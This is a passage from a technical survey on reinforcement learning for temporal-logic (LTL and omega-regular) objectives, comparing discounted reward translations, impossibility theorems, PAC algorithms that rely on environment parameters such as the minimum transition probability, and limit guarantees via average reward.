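*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out another difficulty with undiscounted learning. When the agent can loop through the same states, the equations that Q-learning tries to solve may have several solutions. If every estimate starts at 1, the algorithm may never lower any of them. Later schemes therefore rely on discounting.

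*LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022) describes a software tool that multiplies future reward by a factor η after each positive reward and leaves it undiscounted at all other steps. Discounting only when the automaton accepts is also called "eventual discounting", from the title of *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023). Under such a rule, a run with k accepting transitions earns a fraction 1 − ηᵏ of what a run that accepts forever earns. This is the formula for the random exit with η in place of ζ, so the same condition on f_max and δ applies. Unrewarded steps do not reduce future reward, so the problem of several solutions can remain.

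At LCRL's default of η = 0.95, a policy that always takes 20 accepting transitions and then fails earns 64% of the maximum, which is more than a policy that satisfies the formula in 60% of runs and earns nothing in the rest. Hasanbeig and colleagues write that the discount factor "has to be tuned with care", but in the same paper they list low sensitivity to careless tuning as one of the tool's strengths. Both statements can be true of their benchmarks, but only the warning holds for an unknown environment.

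Bozkurt and colleagues discount every step, at two different rates. In an accepting state the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. Elsewhere it receives nothing and discounts by γ, which is closer to 1. They prove that if both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the value of each policy approaches its satisfaction probability. The learner then gets both a policy and an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, there is some γ′ above which the reward-optimal policy is also optimal for the formula. In the proof, γ′ must keep the error in every value within half the smallest nonzero difference between two policies' satisfaction probabilities, and again the learner doesn't know that difference.

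Even at the settings used in their experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a reward-optimal agent can choose a policy that risks failing the specification. Suppose an agent patrols a large building and takes 1,000 unrewarded steps between accepting states. The patrol satisfies its formula with certainty, but its value v satisfies v = 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ · v, which gives v ≈ 0.50. An alternative that succeeds only 60% of the time, but when it does soon reaches a state where it accepts at every step, has a value of about 0.6, so the reward-optimal agent would choose it over the patrol.

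### Setting the parameters from visit counts

In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) tries to explain how a designer should choose the parameters. The scheme, which Shao and Marta Kwiatkowska first published in 2023, extends the product MDP with a counter of accepting visits. Rewards may vary with the counter but never exceed a cap U. The discount factor is 1 − R after a reward of R and γ after an unrewarded step.

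The thesis recommends

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D),

where C is the expected number of accepting visits in a run that ends in failure, D the expected number of unrewarded steps before a successful run settles, and N the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. This is more useful than a bare statement that good parameters exist. But C, D and N all depend on the transition probabilities, and the recommendation assumes a gap of about 0.5 between the satisfaction probabilities of the best policy and the next best.

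The thesis's example shows that even a designer who knows these numbers can't rely on the recipe. An agent on a grid can go up into a corridor with nine accepting steps, after which it fails permanently. Or it can go down to a gate, where it has a 0.8 probability of getting through to a path that ends in a permanently accepting cell. Shao takes C and D to be about 10 and N to be 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The theorem allows any rewards up to U, so suppose every reward is 0.1. Nine of them are worth 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61, and at most two unrewarded steps come first, so going up earns at least 0.55. Going down takes ten unrewarded steps before the permanent reward begins, so it earns about 0.8 · 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.48, which is less than the policy that always fails.

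Shao avoided this problem in the experiments by using γ = 0.99 and rewards that rose with the counter, and the learner found the right policy. It no longer found that policy when Shao lowered γ to 0.9 or raised U to 0.5. For designers who can't estimate C, D and N, the thesis offers bounds based on the number of states |S| and the minimum transition probability p_min: |S|/p_min for C and D, and |S| for N. The bound on N is wrong because in a loop of one accepting and one waiting state, where |S| = 2 and the agent leaves the waiting state with probability 0.01 per step, about 100 steps pass between accepting visits.

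Shao's method is more convincing as a way to learn faster. On a slippery eight-by-eight grid, its best versions converged after about 150,000 training steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. Much of the gain came from using each real step to update the estimates for every automaton state, since the learner can compute how the automaton would have moved from each one.

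### A fast action and a slow one

An example with a single choice shows how the threshold moves. An agent must eventually reach a goal, written as the formula "F goal", and has two actions. The fast action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently. The slow action reaches it with probability p at each step and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An agent that keeps taking the slow action eventually reaches the goal, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for the fast action.

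Now let the agent receive a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by γ for each step after the first. The fast action is worth 0.9. The slow action is worth

p + γ(1 − p)p + γ²(1 − p)²p + … = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The slow action earns more than the fast one exactly when 1 − γ < p / (9(1 − p)). For small p, the discount factor γ must be within about p/9 of 1.

| Chance of arrival per step, p | Discount factor needed for the slow action to earn more |
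|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.9877 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9989 |
| 0.0001 | above 0.99999 |

However close to 1 the designer sets γ, there is an environment in which p is small enough to make the wrong action optimal.

Suppose the designer happens to choose a discount factor above the threshold, with γ = 0.999 and p = 0.01. The slow action is then worth 0.91 and the fast one 0.90, so the reward-optimal policy is the right one and the theorem holds. But the slow action's reward is only about 0.01 higher, while its satisfaction probability is 0.1 higher. A learner that gets within 0.01 of the best possible reward, which most practitioners would consider excellent, may therefore take the fast action and fail in one run out of ten.

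At p = 0.009 the reward difference falls below 0.001, and at p = 0.0089 it changes sign. The satisfaction probabilities stay at 1 and 0.9 throughout. Raising γ to 0.9999 would widen the difference at p = 0.01 to about 0.09, but the learner would then have to consider rewards roughly ten times further ahead.

### No discounted reward fits every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that, for reachability, no discounted reward can avoid the threshold if the environment is not modified. Their result covers reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards depending on their own state, and even rewards that depend on the whole history.

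The proof uses an environment much like the fast-or-slow example. Action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability 1 − p₃ at each step. The designer has to fix the reward and the discount factor before learning p₁ and p₃.

1. Suppose first that p₁ = p₃ = 1. Then a₁ always reaches the goal and a₂ never does, so the reward must favour a₁ by some positive margin.
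2. Because of discounting, there is some step t after which everything the agent could still earn is worth less than half that margin.
3. Now lower p₃ so slightly that an agent in the waiting state almost certainly stays there for t steps. Its expected reward barely changes.
4. Lower p₁ slightly as well, so little that a₁ still earns more.

In the new environment, a₂ reaches the goal with probability 1 and a₁ does not, yet a₁ still has the higher reward. Alur and colleagues say a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety. Rewards averaged over an infinite run do not have this weakness for reachability and safety.

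This is compatible with the theorems of Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, who prove that every environment has a good enough parameter, which may differ from one environment to another. Alur and colleagues prove that no single discounted reward, whatever its parameter, is good enough for every environment. A learner in an unknown environment would need such a reward, because its parameter has to be set before the environment is known.

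The schemes may also alter the environment by adding an automaton or an exit, which the theorem does not allow. Alur and colleagues call such changes step-wise sampling-based reductions. The designer may build a new environment around the old one, provided that a simulator can run the new environment without knowing the transition probabilities and takes at most one step in the old environment for each step in the new one. In 2021 they left open whether some reduction of this kind turns every LTL formula into a reward problem with the same optimal policies, without any parameter that depends on the transition probabilities.

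### When near-optimal reward means near-optimal satisfaction

A reduction can keep two different promises, and the literature often proves only the weaker one.

- An optimality-preserving reduction promises that every policy that is exactly optimal for the reward is exactly optimal for the formula.
- A robust reduction promises that for every environment and every ε > 0 there is some ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of the best reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

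Every robust reduction is optimality-preserving, but not every optimality-preserving reduction is robust. A robust reduction tolerates a small shortfall in reward, whereas a robust specification tolerates a small error in the model of the environment. Finite data can never establish that a learned policy is exactly optimal, so optimality preservation alone guarantees nothing about that policy.

The difference is largest for safety. The agent in the earlier example can either wait safely or jump to certain disaster. It receives a reward of 0.001 for each safe step, with a discount factor of 0.999, so waiting forever earns a total of 1. Only a policy that never jumps earns that much, so this reward preserves optimality. But a policy that waits for 10,000 steps and then jumps loses only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the reward, about 0.00005, even though it violates the specification in every run. For any ε′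 > 0, a policy that jumps late enough loses less than ε′.

A less perverse policy also fails. An agent that jumps at random with a probability of one in a million at each step is certain to jump eventually, and it loses about 0.001 of the reward. The random exit of Hahn and colleagues gives the same figures at ζ = 0.999, because each safe step is then an accepting transition. Their result that any ζ works applies here, since some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, but it covers only exactly optimal policies.

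Alur and colleagues prove that a cleverer reduction cannot fix this for safety. No step-wise sampling-based reduction from safety to a robust specification, such as discounted reward, is itself robust if the new problem always has an optimal policy. Suppose one were, and apply it to both the true wait-or-jump environment and the slightly wrong model of it, for which jumping at once is optimal. The reduction can't use the transition probabilities, so it gives both environments the same reward and the same construction, and the two new environments differ as little as the old ones did. Since discounted reward tolerates small model errors, an optimal policy for the new version of the wrong model is near-optimal in the new version of the true environment. A robust reduction would turn it into a policy that is near-optimal for safety in the true environment. But the resulting policy must also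 be optimal for the wrong model, so it jumps, and jumping is not near-optimal in the true environment.

The theorem holds even though the definition of a robust reduction allows ε′ to depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer who could work out the right ε′ for each environment still would not find a reduction of this kind. The theorem does not rule out reductions that take an unlimited number of real steps for each step of the new environment, but Alur and colleagues note that there might then be no bound on how long a single simulated step takes.

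Supporters of reward translation can reasonably reply that Q-learning usually ends with a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state of the product MDP. Policies that jump late or at random are not of this type. Any given environment has finitely many such policies, so there is a smallest reward gap between the optimal ones and the rest. If the learned policy is of this type and falls short of the optimal reward by less than this gap, it is exactly optimal. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue in this way that learning reaches an optimal policy after finitely many steps when states and actions are finite, and add that with function approximators the guarantee holds only asymptotically.

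The reply is correct, and it helps explain why these methods often work on small benchmarks. But in the fast-or-slow example, the gap depends on p, as the discount threshold does. With γ = 0.999, the gap is about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and less than 0.001 at p = 0.009. A learner that doesn't know p can't know how accurate it has to be or when to stop.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues is PAC-learnable, so the trouble does not lie in learning the reward. The paper shows that any uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every tolerance there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. At γ = 0.99999 and a tolerance of 0.01, a horizon of about 460,000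 steps is enough.

So for any fixed discount factors, a learner can get a finite-sample guarantee for the reward. If a known shortfall in reward always implied a known shortfall in satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities, that guarantee would carry over to the formula, and non-finitary formulas would be PAC-learnable. Because they are not, the guarantee must be lost in the step from reward back to specification.

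## The case that some knowledge of the environment restores the guarantee

Some researchers keep both the formula and the finite-sample guarantee but drop the assumption that the learner knows only the size of the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, argue that the number of states and actions does not fully capture an environment's complexity. Two environments with three states each can differ a millionfold in how long it takes before anything decisive happens, so a bound on the number of samples can reasonably depend on that time too. Kearns and Singh (2002) set a precedent for rewards averaged over an infinite run, which are just as sensitive to rare transitions. Their sample bound grows with the time a policy needs to come close to its long-run average.

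On this view, the impossibility theorem shows only that the list of quantities the guarantee may depend on was too short. The lower bound behind the theorem, roughly ln(1/(2δ))/p, is finite once someone supplies a positive minimum for p. Since 2014, researchers have proposed several quantities that could complete the list. They differ in how much data they require and in whether a designer could ever know them.

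### The transition graph

The transition graph records which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gave an early algorithm that relies on this graph. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts, and its proof requires the estimated model to have the same graph as the true environment. The designer also supplies a horizon T, long enough that the optimal policy's chance of reaching an accepting end component within T steps is within ε of its chance of ever reaching one.

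If every estimated transition probability is within ε/(|S|T) of the true one, then any policy's chance of success within T steps differs by at most ε between the model and the real environment. Choosing the best policy in the model therefore lowers the chance of success by at most 2ε, and ignoring everything after step T lowers it by at most another ε. The learner thus finds a policy within 3ε of the optimum after a number of steps polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The size of the automaton affects the computing time but not the number of samples, because the learner is given the automaton's transitions.

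Fu and Topcu write that the learner has identified the graph once it has sampled every action often enough. But no finite sample can show that a transition is impossible. Perez et al. and Asadi et al. both say that the method has to know the graph beforehand.

If some policy satisfies the task with certainty, knowing the graph is enough, because a graph search finds such a policy without any samples. For other tasks it is not enough. Suppose the actions in the three-state example are less reliable. In one environment, taking a₁ from the first state until the agent leaves it leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a dead end with probability 0.1, and a₂ has these probabilities reversed. In the other environment, the actions swap roles. Both environments now have the same graph, but any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two still add up to 1. The optimum is 0.9 in each, so no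 policy is within 0.39 of it in both, and the number of samples again grows as 1/p. Fu and Topcu therefore also need the horizon T.

The test environment had eight states, and the agent had to visit one of them infinitely often. With T = 15 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm stopped after 274,968 steps for a tolerance of 0.01 and after 55,321 steps for a tolerance of 0.05. With the 0.05 tolerance, the policy satisfied the task with probability 0.22 from the first state, compared with an optimum of 0.22445.

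These step counts are too low to support the guarantee. Making the tolerance five times smaller took five times as many steps, but estimating a probability five times more accurately takes 25 times as many samples. The stopping rule compares the variance of each estimate with the required accuracy, but the width of a confidence interval depends on the standard deviation. For a tolerance of 0.01, the proof requires estimating each probability to within about 0.00003. For a transition with probability one half, that takes about 1.2 billion samples, far more than the whole experiment used. The policies were good, but the experiment does not show that the guarantee is achievable with a practical number of samples.

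### The minimum transition probability

A designer who doesn't know the whole transition graph may still know p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes Using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil et al., 2014) proved that a lower bound on p_min is enough for a PAC guarantee on reachability, and described an extension to LTL. The algorithm was purely theoretical. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) calculated that it would need more than a billion steps to change a single estimate on a toy example, and more than 10³⁰⁰ steps on 15 of 16 benchmark tasks.

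Ashok and colleagues made the idea practical by computing an interval that contains the optimal value V* with high probability. For each action, the learner takes the observed frequency of each next state and subtracts a margin of √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)), where n is the number of samples and δ′ the error it allows for that estimate. This leaves some probability unassigned, which the learner treats as failure when computing the lower end of the interval and as success when computing the upper end.

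For example, an action might lead to the goal or to a dead end with probability ½ each, and in five samples the learner might see the goal once and the dead end four times. With an allowed error of 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the dead end has probability at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the action succeeds with probability at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the margin is below 0.05, and the interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55.

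The learner needs p_min to deal with loops. An agent that has been circling among the same states may be stuck forever, or it may eventually find a way out to the goal. The upper end of the interval stays at 1 until the learner has ruled out the second possibility. If an action does have an exit from the loop, each attempt takes it with probability at least p_min, so n attempts all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. The learner can therefore treat the loop as closed once it has tried each action in it

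n ≥ ln(δ′) / ln(1 − p_min)

times. With p_min = 0.01 and an allowed error of 0.001, this takes 688 attempts per action.

The user can stop this algorithm at any time and get an interval that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a best-effort guarantee, because the interval's width depends on the data and can be as large as 1. Ashok and colleagues also prove that some schedule of simulations reaches any requested width, but they describe the number required as infeasibly large.

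They ran the program for 30 minutes on each of the 16 tasks, 11 of them MDPs and the rest two-player games. Given only p_min, it produced an interval for the optimal value narrower than 0.1 on six tasks. On five others the width was still 1, which gives no information about the optimal value. They then told the program how many different next states each action has, which lets it recognise when it has seen every possible transition. The width fell below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 tasks, and on a model of philosophers competing for forks it fell from 1 to 0. Knowing which transitions exist can therefore help far more than knowing only a lower bound on their probabilities.

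### How long a run takes to show its final pattern

Perez and colleagues propose the ε-recurrence time, T. Under a fixed memoryless policy, every run eventually enters a closed set of states. It never leaves this set and keeps visiting every state in it. For such a policy, T is the smallest number of steps such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of that length visits every state of some closed set at least twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all deterministic memoryless policies. The second visit ensures that the run's transitions link all the states of the set in a loop, so the finite run already shows where the infinite run will stay.

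In the three-state example behind the impossibility theorem, the recurrence time T grows as 1/p and is about 2,300 steps at p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1. The hard environments are therefore the ones with a large T.

A designer who knows p_min but not T can use an upper bound that Perez and colleagues prove:

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

The proof considers the worst case, in which the agent can see all the states only by making |S| moves in a row that each have probability p_min. With 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, such a sequence succeeds once in 10¹⁰ attempts, and the bound is about 6 × 10¹¹ steps.

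How loose this bound is depends on the environment. If the agent advances along a chain of 10 states with probability 0.9 per step and otherwise stays where it is, T is about a dozen. If it instead advances with probability 0.1 and otherwise falls back to the start, T is more than two billion. Both chains have 10 states and p_min = 0.1, so a bound that uses only these two numbers must hold for the second chain even when the agent is in the first.

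### The omega-PAC algorithm

Perez and colleagues use T in an algorithm called ω-PAC, which works for every omega-regular objective and needs only runs from the initial state. It proceeds as follows:

1. From T, ε and δ, compute the accuracy α = ε/(|S|T) and the sample threshold k = ln(2|S||A|/δ)/(2α²).
2. Build a model of the product MDP in which any action with fewer than k samples leads straight to permanent success. For all other actions, use the observed frequencies.
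3. Compute the best policy for this model and follow it for T steps from the initial state.
4. Add the observed transitions to the counts and update the model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until everything the current policy can encounter within T steps has k samples. Then return that policy.

Step 2 makes the learner explore. The model is optimistic, so its best policy always looks at least about as good as the true optimum. If the policy is actually much worse, the model must overestimate some action that has too few samples, and the policy has a fair chance of trying that action within T steps. The learner can try such actions only a limited number of times, because each action needs only k samples.

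The returned policy is 6ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. With that probability, all the frequencies that the model uses are within α of the true values. For any policy, the chance of reaching a winning closed set within T steps then differs between the model and the real environment by at most |S|Tα = ε. Runs that have not settled by step T add at most 2ε, so the policy's value in the model is within 3ε of its true value. The value in the model can be up to 3ε too high for the chosen policy and up to 3ε too low for the optimal one, which gives the bound of 6ε. To guarantee a policy within 0.06 of the optimum, a user therefore has to run the algorithm with ε = 0.01.

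This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a model error of one in a billion made an agent jump to certain disaster. The model in that example included a slip that did not exist in reality. A model built from observed frequencies can't make this error, because a transition that never happens has a frequency of 0. It can miss a real slip that has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but in an environment with such a slip T is in the billions, and the required accuracy rises with T.

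Perez and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps on which the current policy is not 9ε-optimal is at most of order |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is high, and doubling T multiplies it by eight, while halving ε multiplies it by 16.

Their first experiment used a small grid in which the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. For these values, the formula for k gives about 71 million samples per state-action pair, or up to 3.4 billion in total. With that many samples, the theorem guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the optimum.

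The second experiment used a chain of eight states. In state s, the agent could continue along the chain or try for permanent success, which it reached with probability 1/2ˢ. Perez and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times at each of several values of k and found that a small k was usually enough, although the theorem requires a k of about 42 million. They conclude that future work could tighten the bounds. Until then, someone who stops early because the policies look good is relying on the experiments rather than the theorem.

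If the designer knows only p_min, the theorem is useless even for tiny environments. With 10 states, two actions and δ = 0.1, the bound is 6 × 10¹¹ steps, which makes k about 10²⁸.

### How far away the target is

T covers every deterministic memoryless policy, including pointless ones. If a building has a lever that does nothing until it breaks, which takes a billion pulls on average, then T is in the billions even for a robot that has no reason to touch the lever. For reachability, a narrower quantity is enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) introduced the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target in the runs that reach it. A limit on this distance excludes the environments that Asadi and colleagues call pathological, but it allows slow policies as long as a good one is quick.

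Knowing this distance turns reachability into a finitary task. Suppose an optimal policy takes L steps on average in its successful runs. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of those runs take longer than L/ε steps. A learner that ignores everything after step L/ε therefore loses at most ε in satisfaction probability, and the remaining finite-horizon task is PAC-learnable. With L = 100 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 10,000 steps.

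Asadi and colleagues extended the quantity to games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. They use a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε and prove a bound that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, L, 1/ε and the inverse of the failure probability. Each player sees only its own states and runs its own algorithm, so neither can build a model of the whole game. Instead, the players learn good actions for the last step first, then work backwards.

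The attacker and defender have to cooperate while they learn, though. Suppose the defender moves first and has one action that immediately lets the attacker reach the target. A hostile defender could take this action in every training game, and the attacker would learn nothing about the rest of the game, where the defender would play after training.

### Why recurrence needs more than reachability

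Expected conditional distance does not help with a task such as "keep returning to the loading bay", because the learner first has to find out in which parts of the environment it can keep returning. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, worked out how much data this takes when the learner has a generative model. They use two quantities:

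- The transient time B is the largest average time, over all deterministic memoryless policies and all starting states, before a run enters the states that it will keep revisiting.
- The internal transition probability p is the smallest nonzero probability of any transition inside a maximal end component, meaning an end component that is not part of a larger one. Only actions that never lead out of the component count.

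Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair. It first records which transitions occur in the samples and uses them to identify the maximal end components. It then merges each component into a single state with an extra action, "stay", that commits the agent to the component for good. The recurrence task becomes a reachability task, in which the agent has to reach a component that contains a target state and stay there. To carry out "stay" in the original environment, the agent picks at random among the actions that keep it inside, so it visits every state of the component infinitely often.

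To identify the components, the learner has to see every transition inside a component at least once, which takes about 1/p samples. It also has to notice every action that can lead out, for which about B samples are enough. Such an action can't have a very small exit probability, because a policy that kept taking it would stay a long time before leaving, and B limits how long any policy stays.

The same reasoning shows why reachability needs only B. Suppose a transition has probability β each time the agent takes some action. In a run that settles after B steps on average, the transition has about B chances to occur, so it changes the probability of reaching the target by at most about βB. The learner can therefore ignore any transition much rarer than ε/B. It cannot do this for recurrence, because an agent inside an end component gives the transition infinitely many chances to occur. Even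 a transition with probability one in a billion then occurs infinitely often, and satisfying the task may depend on it.

The lower bound of Wagner and colleagues rests on an example of this kind. Action a leads with probability ½ to a state in which the agent satisfies the task forever, and otherwise to failure. Action b leads to a pair of states, one of which is a target. From the other, the agent returns to the target with probability β at each step. Action b satisfies the task with probability 1 if β is positive, however small, but never satisfies it if β is 0, in which case a is the right choice. Every policy settles within two steps in both cases, so B does not distinguish them. To get within ¼ of the optimum, a learner has to find out whether β is 0, which takes about 1/p samples if it knows that β is either 0 or at least p.

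Wagner and colleagues extend this example to environments of any size. They also adapt a known result for average rewards to show that reachability can require B/ε² samples. Together, these results show that no algorithm can improve on 1/p + B/ε² by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Either term can dominate. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a loading bay through a door that opens on one attempt in ten million, and every policy settles within 10 steps on average. With ε = 0.05, the first term is 10 million and the second is 4,000. Accepting a larger ε barely helps, because the learner still has to find out whether the door ever opens.

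Now suppose that no internal transition has a probability below 1 in 100, but some policies take 10,000 steps to settle. With ε = 0.01, the first term is 100 and the second is 100 million. In this case, raising the tolerance to 0.1 reduces the total a hundredfold, to about a million.

Safety tasks with a permanent failure state behave like reachability tasks, because avoiding that state is the opposite of reaching it. B is then at least the average time that the slowest-failing policy takes to fail. If a brake fails once in ten million uses, B is at least 10 million, and at ε = 0.05 the bound is about 4 billion samples per state-action pair.

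### Who could know these numbers

The case for this response depends on whether anyone can supply the extra quantity. Each one is a claim about the environment that a designer would have to defend:

| Quantity | What the designer claims |
|---|---|
| Transition graph | Nothing happens that is not on this list |
| p_min | Anything that can happen at all happens at least this often |
| Recurrence time T | Under every memoryless policy, a run almost always shows its final pattern within T steps |
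| Expected conditional distance L | Some optimal policy reaches the target in L steps on average, when it reaches it |
| B and internal p | Every policy settles within B steps on average, and no link inside an end component is rarer than p |

In engineered systems such claims can be easy to defend. A randomized network protocol tosses a fair coin because its designer wrote that into the program. Ashok and colleagues call p_min a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings. They point out that chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates. They also note that p_min can be read from a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, without building all the model's states. Learning is still useful because the system may be too large to analyse in full. On one benchmark with 27,766 states, their program found the exact optimal value after exploring 7% of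 them.

The times T, L and B are harder to obtain. Ashok and colleagues note that computing a horizon like Fu and Topcu's is at least as hard as solving the original problem. Perez and colleagues could state that T was 19 in their grid because they had built it.

In open environments, such as roads and hospitals, even p_min usually can't be established. A safety engineer can often show that a brake fails at most once in ten million uses, but the p_min assumption requires showing that the brake either never fails or fails at least at some known rate. Ordinary reliability testing doesn't show this, and better engineering makes the assumption harder to defend because it makes failures rarer. The author of a simulator can read p_min from the code, but the guarantee then holds only for the simulator, which leaves out every event the author did not think of.

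The learner can't obtain the number from its own data, because an exit that never appears in the data may be impossible or just rare. Palasamudram and colleagues describe these parameters as typically unknown in reinforcement learning, and Wagner and colleagues concede that suitable values of B and p may not be available in practice.

### What happens if the assumed value is wrong

If the designer assumes a p_min below the true value, the guarantee still holds, but more attempts are needed. For example, if the true value is 0.01 and the designer assumes 0.000001, the number of attempts needed to close a loop rises from 688 to about 6.9 million.

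The opposite mistake removes the guarantee without any warning. Suppose the designer assumes p_min = 0.01, but a robot's supposedly safe waiting position has a slip probability of one in 100,000. After 688 attempts without a slip, the learner concludes that the robot can wait there forever, with a calculated 0.1% chance of being wrong. But at the true slip probability, 688 attempts would show no slip 99.3% of the time. The robot then waits where it is certain to slip eventually, although its certificate lists the probability of permanent safety as close to 1. A best-effort interval fails in the same way because its upper end also relies on p_min.

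A wrong p_min does less damage for reachability. The lower end of the interval depends almost entirely on transitions that the learner has seen, so a guarantee that the policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 still largely holds. But the guarantee that no other policy does much better fails.

The same happens with expected conditional distance. In the earlier example, the fast action succeeds with probability 0.9, while the slow action succeeds with certainty but takes 10,000 steps on average. A designer who wrongly assumes L = 100 and wants ε = 0.01 looks only 10,000 steps ahead. The slow action succeeds within that time with probability 0.63, so the learner picks the fast one. Its policy is 0.1 below the optimum, ten times the tolerance, but still reaches the goal in 90% of runs.

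The same does not hold for safety, because a safety guarantee covers events that have not happened. To certify that a policy stays safe forever with high probability, the learner must rule out slips it has never seen, and it can do so only by relying on the designer's assumption.

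## The case for guarantees that hold only in the limit

A guarantee that rests on knowledge of the environment can fail if the designer supplies a wrong number. Some researchers therefore ask the designer for nothing and give up the deadline instead. Their learner outputs an endless sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, and the guarantee is that, with probability 1,

V(π_n) → V* as n → ∞.

The impossibility theorems allow this, because they rule out only a number of samples fixed in advance for every environment.

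This guarantee is weak, yet many popular methods lack it. With a fixed discount factor, a Q-learner in the fast-or-slow example settles on the wrong action whenever p is small enough, and more data doesn't correct the error. A guarantee in the limit rules out such permanent errors. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, call such a guarantee "close to the best one can hope for here", because the PAC alternatives depend on quantities that the learner can't observe.

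### From a formula to an average reward

One way to get such a guarantee is to replace discounted reward with the average reward per step over an infinite run. Average rewards can express reachability and safety exactly, but recurrence is harder. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only the labels of a run works in every environment for "G F b", which requires b to hold infinitely often. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 whenever b holds. One action always leads to a loop in which b holds at every thousandth step, and another leads with probability 0.9 to a state in which b always holds and otherwise to a dead end. The first action is certain to satisfy the formula, but its expected average reward is 0.001 and the second's is 0.9, so maximizing reward favors the second. Alur and colleagues listed as their first open problem whether a machine designed for an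 environment's particular states and actions could avoid this for every LTL formula.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can, and showed that the machine needs memory. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, and it can either stay at home or drive to the station and back. Every successful run ends with the car staying at home forever, so its average reward is the reward for one step at home. A car that never leaves home gets the same average but fails the task. One visit doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps, so no reward that depends only on the current transition can distinguish the two runs, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

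Their construction is easiest to follow when the transition graph is known:

1. Find the accepting end components of the product MDP. Reduce each to a smaller one with a single prescribed action per state, so that an agent following these actions keeps visiting an accepting state.
2. Pay 1 for every step in such a component, whether or not the automaton accepts at that step.
3. If the agent ever departs from the prescribed action there, pay 0 from then on.

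An accepting end component may also contain a loop that avoids the accepting states, and without the prescribed actions an agent could collect full reward by circling in it. With these actions, a run earns an average reward of 1 if it commits to an accepting component and 0 if it doesn't, no matter how often the accepting transitions occur.

When the graph is unknown, the machine also records every transition that has occurred in the current run and computes the components from those. If the agent departs from the prescribed action, the rewards stop only until a new transition appears. The machine may wrongly classify a set of states as closed because no exit has occurred yet. But if the agent stays in that set and keeps taking an action that can lead out of it, an exit eventually occurs with probability 1, and the machine corrects the error.

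As a result, no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the best achievable values of the two are equal. So a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability, with the same ε in every environment. No translation to discounted rewards achieves this. The result is consistent with the theorem ruling out robust reductions from safety, because that theorem covers only reductions to robust specifications, and average reward is not one. The remaining difficulty is in learning, since average rewards have no PAC algorithm either.

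The machine also needs a lot of memory. Even with only 20 possible transitions in the product, it might have to remember any of about a million sets of transitions. If the designer supplies the graph, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

### Raising the discount factor step by step

Le and colleagues learn the average reward by solving a sequence of discounted problems, for which PAC algorithms exist. In round k, they run such an algorithm with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k².

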